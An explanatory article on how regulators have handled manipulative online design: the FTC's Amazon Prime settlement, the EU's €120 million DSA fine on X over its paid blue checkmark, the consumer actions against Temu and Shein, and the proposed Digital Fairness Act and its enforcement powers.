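Amazon's American customers had to use the long cancellation process until April 2023. That June, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, sued Amazon. The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on negative option sales. Under the act, a company must disclose the terms clearly before it takes billing information, obtain express informed consent to the charge, and offer a simple way to stop recurring payments.

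Customers could join Prime with one or two clicks at checkout. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and choices among fifteen options. The "End Membership" button on the first page led to a page about the benefits the customer would lose, then to a page of other payment plans, and only then to a page where the customer could cancel. Several buttons along the way took customers out of the process without cancelling the membership.

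Amazon employees called the process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Business Insider reported in 2022 that, according to internal documents, Prime cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017 after the new process launched. That figure doesn't show how many people gave up trying to cancel, because some may have switched to a cheaper plan or decided to stay when reminded about free delivery. The complaint also alleged that Amazon's leadership had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would hurt revenue.

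The judge, John Chun, ruled in September 2025 that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking customers' billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether the old cancellation path was simple enough, but Amazon settled on 25 September, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

The $2.5 billion settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, so the refunds come to an average of about $43 each. Customers who had joined through the disputed sign-up pages and hardly used Prime were to get up to $51 automatically, while others had to file a claim. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

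The American case took longer but led to refunds, and the FTC had access to internal documents that a consumer group clicking through the website could not have seen. Neither case produced a ruling on how many clicks are too many. Under the DFA, a court could compare the design with an explicit requirement that cancelling take only a few clicks, and would have much less need for a company's emails.

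### How many people pay for subscriptions they no longer want?

According to Freshfields, 51% of respondents to the Fitness Check survey had bought, used, renewed or cancelled a digital subscription in the previous year, and 33% had started a free trial. Freshfields also reports that 29% of consumers said their free trials often converted automatically into paid subscriptions. Some of them presumably wanted to keep the subscription, so this figure does not measure unwanted subscriptions.

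In 2023, while preparing its own subscription law, the British government estimated that 9.7 million of the country's 155 million active subscriptions were unwanted and that they cost consumers £1.6 billion a year. This is about 6% of subscriptions, at an average of roughly £165 a year each. The estimate relies on people's own reports, so it misses subscriptions they have entirely forgotten.

C+R Research found signs of this problem in a 2022 survey of 1,000 Americans. Their quick guesses of their monthly spending on subscriptions averaged $86, but the average rose to $219 when they went through the categories one by one. Forty-two percent said they had stopped using a subscription but forgotten they were still paying for it. An online survey like this is not strong evidence for an exact percentage, but such a large gap between the two spending estimates is hard to dismiss.

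Records of what people did are more reliable. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, 2006) analyzed the attendance and payment data of 7,752 members of three American gyms. On average, 2.3 full months passed between members' last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187. Some may have meant to go back, which is a common reason to keep a gym membership but a less likely reason to keep a streaming service.

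In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured customers' inattention using data from a large card network on ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, a subscription may stop unless the customer supplies the new number, so the customer has to decide whether the service is worth keeping, much as they would under Article 20. The economists found that cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced. They estimated that inattention increased the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

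Part of that jump could come from people who wanted the service but didn't bother to enter a new card number. The confirmation under Article 20 can be a single tap, so it would probably end fewer subscriptions than a new card does. But at the upper end of the range, most of the revenue comes from people who would have cancelled if they had been paying attention, and the effort of entering a card number seems unlikely to explain all of that.

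### The case for automatic conversion

Companies argue that most people who start a trial hope to keep the service, so asking them again is a nuisance and can do harm. The argument is strongest for services that work in the background. If a backup service stops on day 31 because a customer missed an e-mail, the customer may not find out until their laptop breaks. Being locked out of a password manager while travelling would be nearly as bad. Automatic conversion lets customers decide once and not think about it again, which is part of what they are paying for.

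Companies also use the income from conversions to pay for the trials. With fewer conversions, they might shorten the free period or stop offering trials. Newspapers are particularly worried. epd medien, a German media news service, reports that the publishers' associations BDZV and MVFP think the proposal would dangerously restrict the digital press's business models. They object to new information duties and to bans on successful forms of subscription.

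The backup example is a good reason to end trials carefully, but it doesn't justify charging customers without asking them. The company could keep the customer's files for another 30 days, pause new backups and show a warning on the laptop. Someone who relies on the service will tap "accept" once they see the warning. At worst, a streaming subscriber has to press a button before the next episode.

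The argument about funding trials is awkward for the companies. If trials depend on income from people who would have refused to pay when asked, forgetful customers are paying for everyone else's free month. Some trials might well disappear under the DFA, and people who always cancel in time would lose out, but that seems acceptable.

Automatic conversion may serve publishers less well than they think. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2023), by Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain, reports a large experiment with a European newspaper. Some readers saw a trial offer that would renew automatically, and others saw one that would simply end. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers took the automatic version, apparently because many people know that they forget to cancel. The automatic version produced more paying subscribers at first, because many of those who accepted it stayed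 on. But over two years, readers who had seen it were about 10% less likely to have subscribed at all.

This result came from one newspaper, and a service that people sign up for on impulse might get a different one. A newspaper that depends on this quarter's revenue could also suffer before any new readers arrived. Still, under Article 20 every competitor would have to ask customers to confirm at the same time, so a publisher that dropped silent conversion would no longer lose income that its rivals kept. Nordqvist suggests that companies would have to track how many customers confirm the paid plan and how many stay beyond the first bill. Those figures would probably be lower than today's conversion rates, but a better guide to how many people want the product.

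## How rules on manipulative design have been enforced so far

The WhatsApp and Amazon Prime cases ended in promises because consumer authorities negotiated with the companies instead of fining them. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission itself investigate very large online platforms, decide the cases and impose fines. It began to apply to the first of these platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, in August 2023. The Commission's first fine under the act was partly for a manipulative design, the blue checkmark on the social network X.

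### The blue checkmark on X

Twitter introduced the checkmark in 2009 to stop people from impersonating celebrities, and applicants had to prove who they were to receive it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), Twitter began selling the checkmark for $7.99 a month in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Impersonators of the basketball player LeBron James and the drug maker Eli Lilly soon had checkmarks, and Twitter paused sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, buyers needed a phone number and an account at least 90 days old, but still did not have to prove their identity. The badge looked almost the same as before, and clicking on it brought up the words "This account is verified".

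The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and adopted its decision on 5 December 2025. It fined X €120 million, including €45 million for the checkmark. The rest was for an advertising archive that people could hardly search and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

Over 13 years, users had learned that a checkmark meant someone had checked the account, and the Commission's case against X under Article 25 started from that expectation. X kept the checkmark but stopped doing most of the checks. Using X's own staffing figures, the Commission calculated that reviewers spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on an average application. X also ranked paying subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that payment was the reason. Its explanation of the checkmark's new meaning was on a help page three clicks from the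 timeline. The Commission also cited a 2023 survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the checkmark still required proof of identity.

X replied that the Commission should have issued guidelines before enforcing the ban, that press coverage had told users about the change, and that the evidence of deception was too weak. The Commission answered that guidelines are optional and that most of the coverage was in English, while people in the EU use X in up to 24 official languages. It also denied that it had to test consumers' reactions in every case. It considered such testing disproportionate for a straightforward infringement, and relied by analogy on the UCPD's principle that the average consumer test is not a statistical one.

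That reasoning works for a badge that makes a false claim, but it would be less convincing for a confusing menu, where everything on the screen may be true. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, similarly expects that the Commission may need other investigative tools to prove that TikTok's feed is addictive. Most of the evidence against X was public, so outside researchers could in principle have reached the same conclusions.

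X also accused the Commission of stretching the word "decisions", since people who look at a checkmark are not buying anything. The Commission replied that the DSA exempts practices covered by the UCPD, which already deals with transactional decisions, so Article 25 must cover other kinds, such as deciding whether to trust an account. This is a good argument, but it also confirms that the Commission cannot use Article 25 against ordinary sales tricks. X was selling the checkmark, inviting users to "Upgrade to get verified", but the Commission avoided the exemption by focusing on the people who saw the badge instead of those who paid for it.

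The €45 million fine for the checkmark was not very large. X has more than 100 million users in the EU, and around 225,000 subscriptions at $7.99 a month would have brought in that much over the 27 months of the infringement. Subscribers also paid for other features, so only part of that income came from the deception. The Commission called the infringement particularly serious but reduced the fine because the law was new and this was the first decision under it.

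### What X changed, and its appeal

Between May and September 2025, X showed users a banner explaining the checkmark. X said the banner received over 90 million views, but the Commission considered it insufficient because it was temporary and each user saw it only once. In its decision, the Commission gave X 90 working days to end the deception. It suggested that X stop describing accounts as verified without a reliable check, explain the checkmark more prominently and stop misleadingly promoting the accounts that carry it.

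X submitted proposals for the checkmark in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By July it had changed the checkmark, as The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports. The plan the Commission accepted that month covered only the advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

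It is doubtful whether the changes solved the problem. In *Renting credibility*, an article for BEUC published two weeks later, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) say the checkmark still confuses users and helps scammers. They see the greater danger in how X's algorithm treats accounts that have one.

X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Musk each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. The Commission had held them and another holding company jointly liable. xAI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, either to annul it as far as it concerns xAI Holdings or to cancel the fines, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) reports that X also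 objects to the conditions placed on its access to the Commission's evidence.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to join the case on Musk's side, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine, as BNN Bloomberg's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026) reports. The court had not yet ruled. Its judgment could also affect the DFA, because Article 10(1) borrows much of its wording from Article 25. If the judges explain what it means for an interface to deceive people, designers will have guidance that the Commission has not given them. But the court could instead annul the decision because of how the Commission handled documents, possibly without addressing the checkmarks.

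The Commission kept the decision confidential, so designers could not read its reasoning until a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in late January 2026. A confidential decision can stop one company's practice, but it gives other companies little help in avoiding the same mistake.

### Meta's reporting tools

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give Facebook and Instagram users a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also objected to how users could challenge decisions to remove their posts.

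According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission thought Meta had added unnecessary steps to its reporting tools and appeared to use dark patterns that could confuse people and discourage them from reporting. Meta denied breaking the law.

The exemption for consumer law does not apply here, because reporting a post is not a purchase. But preliminary findings are only an accusation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. In X's case, the decision came 17 months after the preliminary findings.

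In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design. It wanted Facebook and Instagram to turn off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and base their recommendations less on engagement, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook's addictive design breaches DSA*. The Next Web's *The EU says autoplay and infinite scroll are illegal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at around $12 billion.

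The Commission objected that Meta's tips and links to mental health resources did not reduce the risks enough. It therefore appears to be relying on the DSA's duty to reduce serious risks rather than on Article 25. The exemption for consumer law limits only Article 25, so the Commission may be able to treat some commercial designs on the very largest platforms as a risk even though it cannot treat them as forbidden dark patterns. It is also asking more of Meta than the DFA would, since the DFA's Article 17 would let companies leave autoplay on until the user switched it off.

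### How a consumer-law case runs

If a design is meant to sell something, national consumer authorities usually handle the case. When it affects several countries, they can act together through the CPC network, as they did against WhatsApp. Under a 2017 regulation, such a case has roughly five steps:

1. **Alert.** An authority that suspects a cross-border infringement warns the Commission and the other authorities.
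2. **Investigation.** The authorities concerned choose one or more of their number to lead and share the evidence they collect. The Commission coordinates if the infringement is likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with at least two-thirds of the EU's population.
3. **Common position.** The authorities set out what they think the company has done wrong and may invite it to propose commitments.
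4. **Commitments.** The company offers changes, and the authorities negotiate over them and accept or reject them.
5. **National enforcement.** If the offer is inadequate or the company breaks its promises, individual authorities can use their powers under national law, including fines.

White & Case's *EU Consumer Protection Cooperation Network finds consumer law breaches* says that consumers harmed by an infringement may also be able to sue. The common position does not itself order the company to do anything. Under the current regulation, the Commission cannot impose the fine, although it often announces these cases, which can make them look like its own decisions.

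### Temu

According to Umweltbundesamt, a warning from the consumer authority in Ireland, where Temu has its European headquarters, prompted a coordinated action against the company in July 2024. Umweltbundesamt led the action for Germany, alongside the Belgian and Irish authorities. In November 2024, the network of national consumer authorities told Temu which practices it considered unlawful. The European Commission's *Commission and national authorities urge Temu to respect EU consumer protection laws* lists fake discounts and pressure selling among them. The authorities also objected to fake reviews and to games that people had to play before entering the shop.

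Agence Europe's *European Commission and national authorities call on Temu to comply* reports that Temu had one month to reply and propose commitments. The authorities accepted its commitments on 26 November 2026, two years after notifying the company and 28 months after launching the action. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) calls the action the broadest of its kind so far, which probably explains some of the delay.

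Several of the promised changes concern designs discussed earlier:

- Temu will remove messages such as "almost sold out" that pressure people to buy, both from its main page and from product listings.
- It will stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" to reach the marketplace.
- It will distinguish real price cuts from comparisons with a general reference price.
- Its order button now makes clear that ordering means paying.

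Temu's commitment on pressure selling may be stricter than a blacklist entry on false stock claims. As the Commission describes it, Temu has to remove low-stock messages because they put people under pressure, even when a product has almost sold out. An authority could hardly have obtained that by proving that particular stock figures were false.

Temu also promised that its future designs would respect the commitments, so it should not be able to bring back the wheel under another name. National authorities will monitor this and can fine Temu if it breaks the commitments. But the agreement did not require Temu to pay a fine, and it can keep what the old designs earned. This gives companies little reason to reach an agreement quickly. If low-stock messages raise revenue by 2.9%, the average in the retail experiments described earlier, a marketplace with sales of €1 billion a year would take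 in about €58 million extra during two years of talks.

### Temu's separate €200 million fine

While the consumer authorities were negotiating, the Commission fined Temu €200 million under the DSA. On 26 October 2026, Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported that the Commission had accepted the company's plan to comply. Temu got four months to carry it out. Radar Digital's *EU approves Temu plan after €200 million fine* (2026) describes the plan as aimed at illegal products, which suggests that the fine was not for manipulative selling.

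On 17 November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was still doing too little to keep illegal and unsafe products off its marketplace. Nine days later the national consumer authorities accepted the commitments on pressure selling. If a Temu page offered an unsafe toy and said it had almost sold out, the toy would fall under the Commission's case and the message under the national authorities' case.

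### Shein

The authorities of Belgium, France, Ireland and the Netherlands led a similar action against the fashion retailer Shein. On 26 May 2025, they and the Commission announced findings that included fake discounts and pressure selling. The Irish consumer authority also mentions unclear information about consumers' rights (CCPC, 2025). Like Temu, Shein had one month to propose commitments. If its response was inadequate, it risked national fines based on its turnover in each country, according to RPC's *SHEIN faces EU scrutiny over consumer law violations* (2025). The network was still investigating other practices and asked Shein for more information.

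In a separate case, France's consumer authority, the DGCCRF, announced in July 2025 that Shein had agreed to pay €40 million, mainly over misleading discounts. Investigators had compared advertised price cuts with earlier prices. They found that 57% of the offers they checked involved no reduction, 19% a smaller one than Shein claimed, and 11% a price increase.

This is much stronger evidence than a screenshot of a crossed-out price, and it shows that a well-equipped national authority doesn't have to wait for the others. The €40 million is also close to what X had to pay over its checkmark. But the French case concerned what Shein told shoppers in France, so an authority in another country where Shein showed the same false discounts would have had to bring its own case or rely on the joint action.

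### Comparing the two routes

| | DSA, very large platforms | Consumer law, joint CPC action |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | National authorities, with the Commission often coordinating |
| Designs within reach | Those that distort decisions outside consumer and data protection law, plus designs that create serious risks | Those that affect what consumers buy, pay for or keep |
| Main example | X's checkmark | Temu's pressure selling |
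| Time taken | Almost 24 months from opening to decision | 28 months from launch to commitments |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | At least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned |
| Penalty in the example | €45 million | No fine as part of the agreement |

Neither route was quick. The action against Temu took slightly longer, but it covered many more practices. The earlier WhatsApp case took 20 months from complaint to commitments, and the Amazon Prime case took about 15. Companies that negotiate changes are also less likely to challenge them in court. X's fine, by contrast, was still under appeal more than nine months after the Commission imposed it.

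The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, while the 4% under consumer law applies only to turnover in the countries concerned. For a marketplace with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from those countries, the maximum is €1.2 billion under the DSA and €160 million under consumer law, although countries may set a higher maximum for the latter. National authorities would also have to impose the consumer law fine themselves after the joint action had failed.

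A single decision-maker can settle a disagreement faster. The board of national DSA regulators considered X's plan for its advertising archive and data for researchers insufficient, but the Commission only had to take the board's opinion into account. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The outcome then depends heavily on how strict the Commission wants to be. In a joint consumer action, by contrast, an authority that thinks a company has offered too little may still be able to bring a national case.

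### Why sales tricks go to national authorities

Because of the exemption in Article 25(2) of the DSA, the Commission had to leave Temu's "almost sold out" messages to the consumer authorities, even though it could fine Temu, a very large platform, heavily over unsafe products. Without the exemption, the Commission could probably have treated the messages as a breach of the DSA if it could show they were deceptive.

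Legislators divided the work this way because traders already had to follow the UCPD, and two bans on the same button could have led to conflicting decisions. The exemption also keeps similar shops under the same law whether or not they are platforms. But it oddly leaves the Commission with its strongest powers over designs that affect trust or reporting, and much weaker ones over designs that cost consumers money directly.

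National authorities also differ in what they can do. The Dutch authority could itself fine Epic Games over the Fortnite timers, whereas the Irish consumer authority generally has to go to court to obtain a large fine. In Germany, consumer associations bring many of the cases, as they did against Planet49, and the result is more often a court order to stop the practice than a fine. The same fake discount can therefore lead to a €40 million payment in one country and an order to change the website in another.

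Enforcement also depends on money and staff. To check discounts as the French investigators did, an authority needs people who can record thousands of prices over time. A small country's authority would bear the full cost of such a case while formally protecting only its own consumers, so it has a strong incentive to wait for a larger neighbour to act first. Joint actions spread the cost, but a few authorities still do most of the work, and consumers in the other countries have to wait for them to finish.

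## Who would enforce the ban, and with what penalties

The Commission wants to handle the largest consumer cases itself instead of relying on national authorities. Together with the DFA, it proposed a new Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation that would let it investigate traders and fine them directly. At present, the Commission helps organise joint actions but cannot enforce consumer law, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). National authorities would keep the smaller cases, so whether they or the Commission acted against a fake countdown would depend on how many countries it reached.

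| Where the practice harms consumers | Who would decide | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| One country | That country's authority or courts | Set by national law |
| Several countries | National authorities acting together through the CPC network | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover is unknown |
| Most of the EU | The Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

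Enforcement could remain weakest in purely domestic cases. German law today allows fines for unfair practices only in coordinated EU actions, so a German shop that uses a dark pattern only on German customers normally faces a court order at most.

### Why the Commission needs a regulation

The Court of Justice held in 1986 that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private person, so a trader is bound only by the national law that implements it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the reason given in Recital 5 of the DFA for the change of legal form is that the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

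The Commission could in theory enforce consumer law by applying the national laws that implement it, as the European Central Bank does with the EU's banking directives when it supervises large banks. But a single case against a marketplace might then involve 27 statutes, each with its own case law. Replacing the directive is much simpler.

The Commission's new powers would not cover the Consumer Rights Directive, however, because it would remain a directive. If a checkout page combined a false stock claim with a missing withdrawal button, the Commission could pursue the stock claim under the DFA, while national authorities would presumably still handle the missing button. The Commission also plans to amend seven existing regulations through the CPC proposal, including those on passenger rights and geo-blocking. All seven apply directly, so it may intend to enforce some of them itself.

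### From a complaint to an open case

Suppose a clothing marketplace based outside the EU shows "only 3 left" on thousands of listings, and its server makes up the number. A shopper in Porto orders six of one coat and receives all six. She tells a consumer association, which repeats the test on 40 other products with similar results.

The association can complain to the Portuguese authority. If it has the right, it can also send an "external alert" to the Commission and the authorities of every country affected. But under the current CPC Regulation, nobody has to act on these alerts. In *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement of EU laws*, BEUC and ECC-Net (2026) asked for the revision to make cooperation with organisations like theirs more structured, since they often detect widespread infringements. BEUC expects the proposal to involve organisations more closely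 after they submit an alert.

The authorities could also find the practice in a sweep, though one that only looked at web pages would probably miss it. An employee who has seen the code would be a better source. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers already protects people who report breaches of consumer law at their workplace.

The Portuguese authority makes test purchases, which it may do under a false name, and finds the same design in every language version of the site. Under the current rules, it would warn its counterparts, and they would begin a joint action like the one against Temu, which took 28 months. ECC-Net's *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026) lists gaps in speed among the main concerns about that system. The proposal would set timelines for the key steps of joint actions and let the Commission itself open a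 case when a practice is as widespread as this one.

### What counts as a Union dimension

Under Article 30(4) of the DFA, the Commission could act against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current CPC Regulation, these must affect at least two-thirds of the member states, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population, which means at least 18 countries and about 300 million people. The new regulation could set a different threshold, but the Commission would have had little reason to keep the term if it wanted a very different meaning.

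A practice must meet both the country and population thresholds. If it were confined to Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, it would cover countries with roughly two-thirds of the EU's people but fall 13 countries short. A practice found in every EU country except Germany, France and Italy would easily meet the country threshold, but those countries have only a little over half the EU's population.

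A marketplace that uses one design everywhere easily meets the test. It could try to avoid Commission enforcement by removing the false numbers in ten small countries, leaving them in 17. National authorities could still act jointly, but the maximum fine would be much lower. Parliament and Council could prevent this by allowing the Commission to act whenever a practice reaches a certain number of consumers, however many countries they live in.

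Most of the groups that commented on the revision accept a larger role for the Commission. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of national consumer organisations, wanted the Commission to enforce the rules in high-impact cases across the EU, drawing on the DSA, and national authorities to remain responsible for other cases. The retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe say a stronger Commission could help, provided its powers are "clearly defined and proportionate". EuroCommerce (2026) had earlier asked for a less centralised approach that would make it easier for authorities to start joint actions involving all member states.

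### What the Commission could demand

To prove that the stock figures are false, the Commission would need the marketplace's internal records. The current CPC Regulation gives national authorities at least the power to demand documents and data from the trader, trace payments through banks, and inspect business premises. The DSA gives the Commission similar powers and also lets it order a very large platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them.

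That last power would be the most useful here, because an investigator who could read the function that produces "only 3 left" would see whether it looked up the inventory or picked a random number. The DSA also allows fines of up to 1% of turnover for incorrect or misleading answers, which gives companies good reason to hand over the correct file. If the CPC Regulation gave the Commission weaker powers than the DSA, the ban on false stock claims would be among the hardest on the blacklist to enforce.

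Assuming the entry on false stock claims survives the negotiations, the Commission would not have to show that the message changed anyone's decision. It would presumably send the marketplace its preliminary findings, let it inspect the file and reply, and then decide. The marketplace could offer commitments during this process. If the Commission accepted them without a fine, as national authorities did with Temu, the larger maximum fine would have served only as a threat.

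### How large the fines could be

If the marketplace has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €1 billion in the countries concerned, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of the €20 billion, or €1.2 billion, under Article 35(6) of the DFA. In a joint action by national authorities, Article 35(3) requires each country to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the €1 billion, or €40 million.

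The Commission's maximum is 30 times as high. Raising the rate from 4% to 6% multiplies the maximum by 1.5, and counting worldwide sales multiplies it by another 20. For a European retailer that sells only in the countries concerned, the maximum on the same €1 billion would rise from €40 million to €60 million. The change would therefore mainly affect global companies. This suits the retail associations, which complain of unfair competition from businesses outside the EU that ignore its rules.

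The maximum fine of €40 million might be less than the design brought in. An earlier estimate was that low-stock messages earned a marketplace of this size €58 million in extra sales over two years. Only part of that would be profit, but the company might also never be caught. If it expected to pay the maximum one time in four, the fine would average €10 million.

Authorities rarely impose the maximum. Under the UCPD, they consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, what the trader gained or avoided losing, whether it compensated consumers, and whether other countries have already fined it. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would improve how authorities coordinate penalties, for example when they collect fines in different countries. Without coordination, five authorities could each fine the marketplace for the same invented number, or none could fine it because each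 assumed another would.

Article 35(4) requires a maximum fine of at least €2 million when the trader's turnover is unknown. That is 4% of a €50 million turnover, so a company that sells more than that in the countries concerned could gain by concealing its accounts. When an authority can estimate turnover from payment data, using that estimate would be better than using the flat amount.

Companies outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with the authorities, including by answering the Commission's letters. But the representative could not make a company pay a penalty if it had no assets in Europe. A large marketplace usually has warehouses, subsidiaries or money owed to it in the EU, while an app developer with a rented server may have none of these.

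### If the Digital Services Act also applies

If the marketplace had 60 million monthly users in the EU, it would be a very large platform under the DSA. On the most natural reading of the two laws, the invented stock figures would still fall under the DFA because they are meant to sell something. But the Commission would now enforce both laws. If the marketplace also recommended unsafe coats, the Commission could investigate the stock figures under the DFA and the recommendations under the DSA.

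Different authorities would be responsible for smaller platforms. Under the DSA, the authority in the platform's country of main establishment usually leads. Under consumer law, authorities in the countries where consumers live can also act. A Dutch marketplace with customers in Belgium might therefore face a Dutch digital regulator over its reporting tools and a Belgian consumer authority over its countdown timers.

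In theory, two cases against a very large platform could lead to two fines of 6% each, or €2.4 billion for the marketplace. EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct, but in *bpost*, a 2022 case about a Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice accepted two sets of proceedings if the laws pursue different aims and make the overlap foreseeable, the authorities coordinate closely, and the combined penalty is proportionate. Coordination should be easier with one institution running both cases. The company could still argue that a single design is a single offence, especially if the Commission treated pressure selling as both a dark pattern and a systemic risk.

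If the Commission handled both kinds of case, a platform could deal with one institution instead of several, which would address part of CCIA Europe's complaint about overlapping digital laws. But the Commission's consumer and digital departments are separate, so it would need a clear rule on which one leads.

### What customers could claim

A fine goes to the public budget, not to a shopper who overpaid for a coat. To get money back, she would rely on the remedies carried over from the UCPD, and her main difficulty would be proving her loss. If the coat cost €120 on the marketplace and €105 elsewhere, she might claim €15, but only if she could persuade a court that she would have found the lower price without the message.

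Hardly anyone would sue over a €15 loss, but since June 2023 a 2020 directive on representative actions has let approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. If 200,000 customers each lost €15, an organisation could claim €3 million for them. The UCPD is on the list of laws the directive covers. The DFA would take its place on that list, so these actions would remain possible.

These actions depend on national rules. In the Netherlands and Portugal, an action can include consumers automatically unless they opt out, whereas German consumers have to register. Under the directive, anyone who lives outside the court's country has to opt in, which makes a single EU-wide action difficult. An organisation also needs money for lawyers and experts before it knows whether it will win.

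A Commission decision that the stock figures were false could greatly help organisations in court. National courts may not contradict a Commission decision under the DSA or competition law. The directive on representative actions lets parties use final decisions by national authorities as evidence, but it doesn't mention Commission decisions. The CPC Regulation would need its own rule, or organisations might have to prove the same facts again.

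Data from collective claims could also help authorities decide what to investigate. For this reason, BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) recommends linking EC-REACT, an EU platform for collective redress, with the CPC network's investigations. The network's current rules also allow it to negotiate refunds as part of a settlement, which would be the easiest way for most people to recover a small sum such as €15.

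### Who should have to prove the case?

BEUC's proposal to make traders prove their compliance would help the shopper in Porto, whose only evidence is six coats and a screenshot. EU consumer law already puts the burden of proof on traders in some cases. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, for example, a trader has to prove that it gave the consumer the required information before the contract. BEUC's rule would go further, because a trader accused under the general ban would have to show that its interface had not manipulated people. A small shop that has never run an experiment could find that almost impossible.

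Fines make it harder to justify fully reversing the burden of proof. A penalty of €1.2 billion is severe enough that the presumption of innocence very probably applies, and the European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions against the accused only within reasonable limits. In competition cases, where fines can be even higher, the Commission has to prove the infringement. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) makes the industry's broader argument that the EU needs to enforce existing law rather than pass new law. That argument is a stronger reason to give investigators better access to evidence than to make companies disprove every complaint.

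A compromise could treat civil claims for money and fines differently. In a civil claim, a court could presume that the stock figure was false if the marketplace refused to produce its records. For a fine, the Commission would still have to prove the case, but it could order the company to hand over its logs and test results. Neither rule would require a small shop to prove that a design choice, such as a grey button, had not influenced anyone.

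### Would the Commission have the staff and independence?

The Commission has had to build its DSA enforcement team largely from scratch. In early 2025 it aimed to have about 200 people by the end of that year. The very large platforms help pay for the work through an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profits. Consumer law has no such fee, and it would be hard to design one for a law that covers airlines, gyms and doorstep sellers as well as platforms.

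With 50 investigators in teams of ten, the Commission could run five large cases at once. If each took two years, as the case against X did, the Commission would finish two or three a year. That might deter the largest companies, but it would leave most infringements to the national authorities, and the Commission's new powers do not increase those authorities' budgets.

The Commission's independence is harder to judge. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but commissioners also propose laws and negotiate trade agreements. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and the US Justice Department has since applied to support Musk in the case over X's fine. A Commission that needed a trade agreement could be tempted to delay a decision against an American or Chinese marketplace,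 and outsiders could not easily tell.

National authorities are not always more independent. France's consumer authority is part of the economy ministry, and a small country may hesitate to act against a company that employs thousands of its people. The present system has the advantage that if one authority holds back, another can act.

Central enforcement could remove that advantage. Under both the DSA and EU competition law, national authorities lose the power to pursue the same conduct once the Commission opens formal proceedings. If the CPC Regulation followed this model, national authorities could not act on a case that had stalled at the Commission. To prevent this, Parliament and Council could include a rule that returns a case to the national authorities if the Commission has issued no preliminary findings within, say, 18 months. They could also require the Commission to publish its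 reasons for closing a case without a decision.

### From the proposal to the first case

Parliament and the Council must now agree on the same text. In Parliament, a committee prepares amendments, led by a rapporteur, the member who drafts its position, and the full Parliament can then vote on them. In the Council, national officials work through the articles until a qualified majority supports a common position, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then meet to settle the differences, and both institutions vote on the result.

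Neither institution has adopted a position on the proposal. Parliament's consumer protection committee discussed the planned act on 9 November, two days before its publication. Ströbele Romero reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who led Parliament's negotiations on the DSA, told the committee that most people can be deceived online and so everyone is vulnerable. Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal Renew group said much the same. If that view prevailed, Parliament might try to weaken the average-consumer test, which would make the general ban easier to enforce but hardly affect the blacklist.

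The centre-left Socialists and Democrats call the act a necessary step. Katarina Barley, one of the group's German members, wants companies to leave addictive features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens warned of a "historic mistake" because large technology companies had asked for the off switch. These early remarks concern the act's content much more than the Commission's power to fine.

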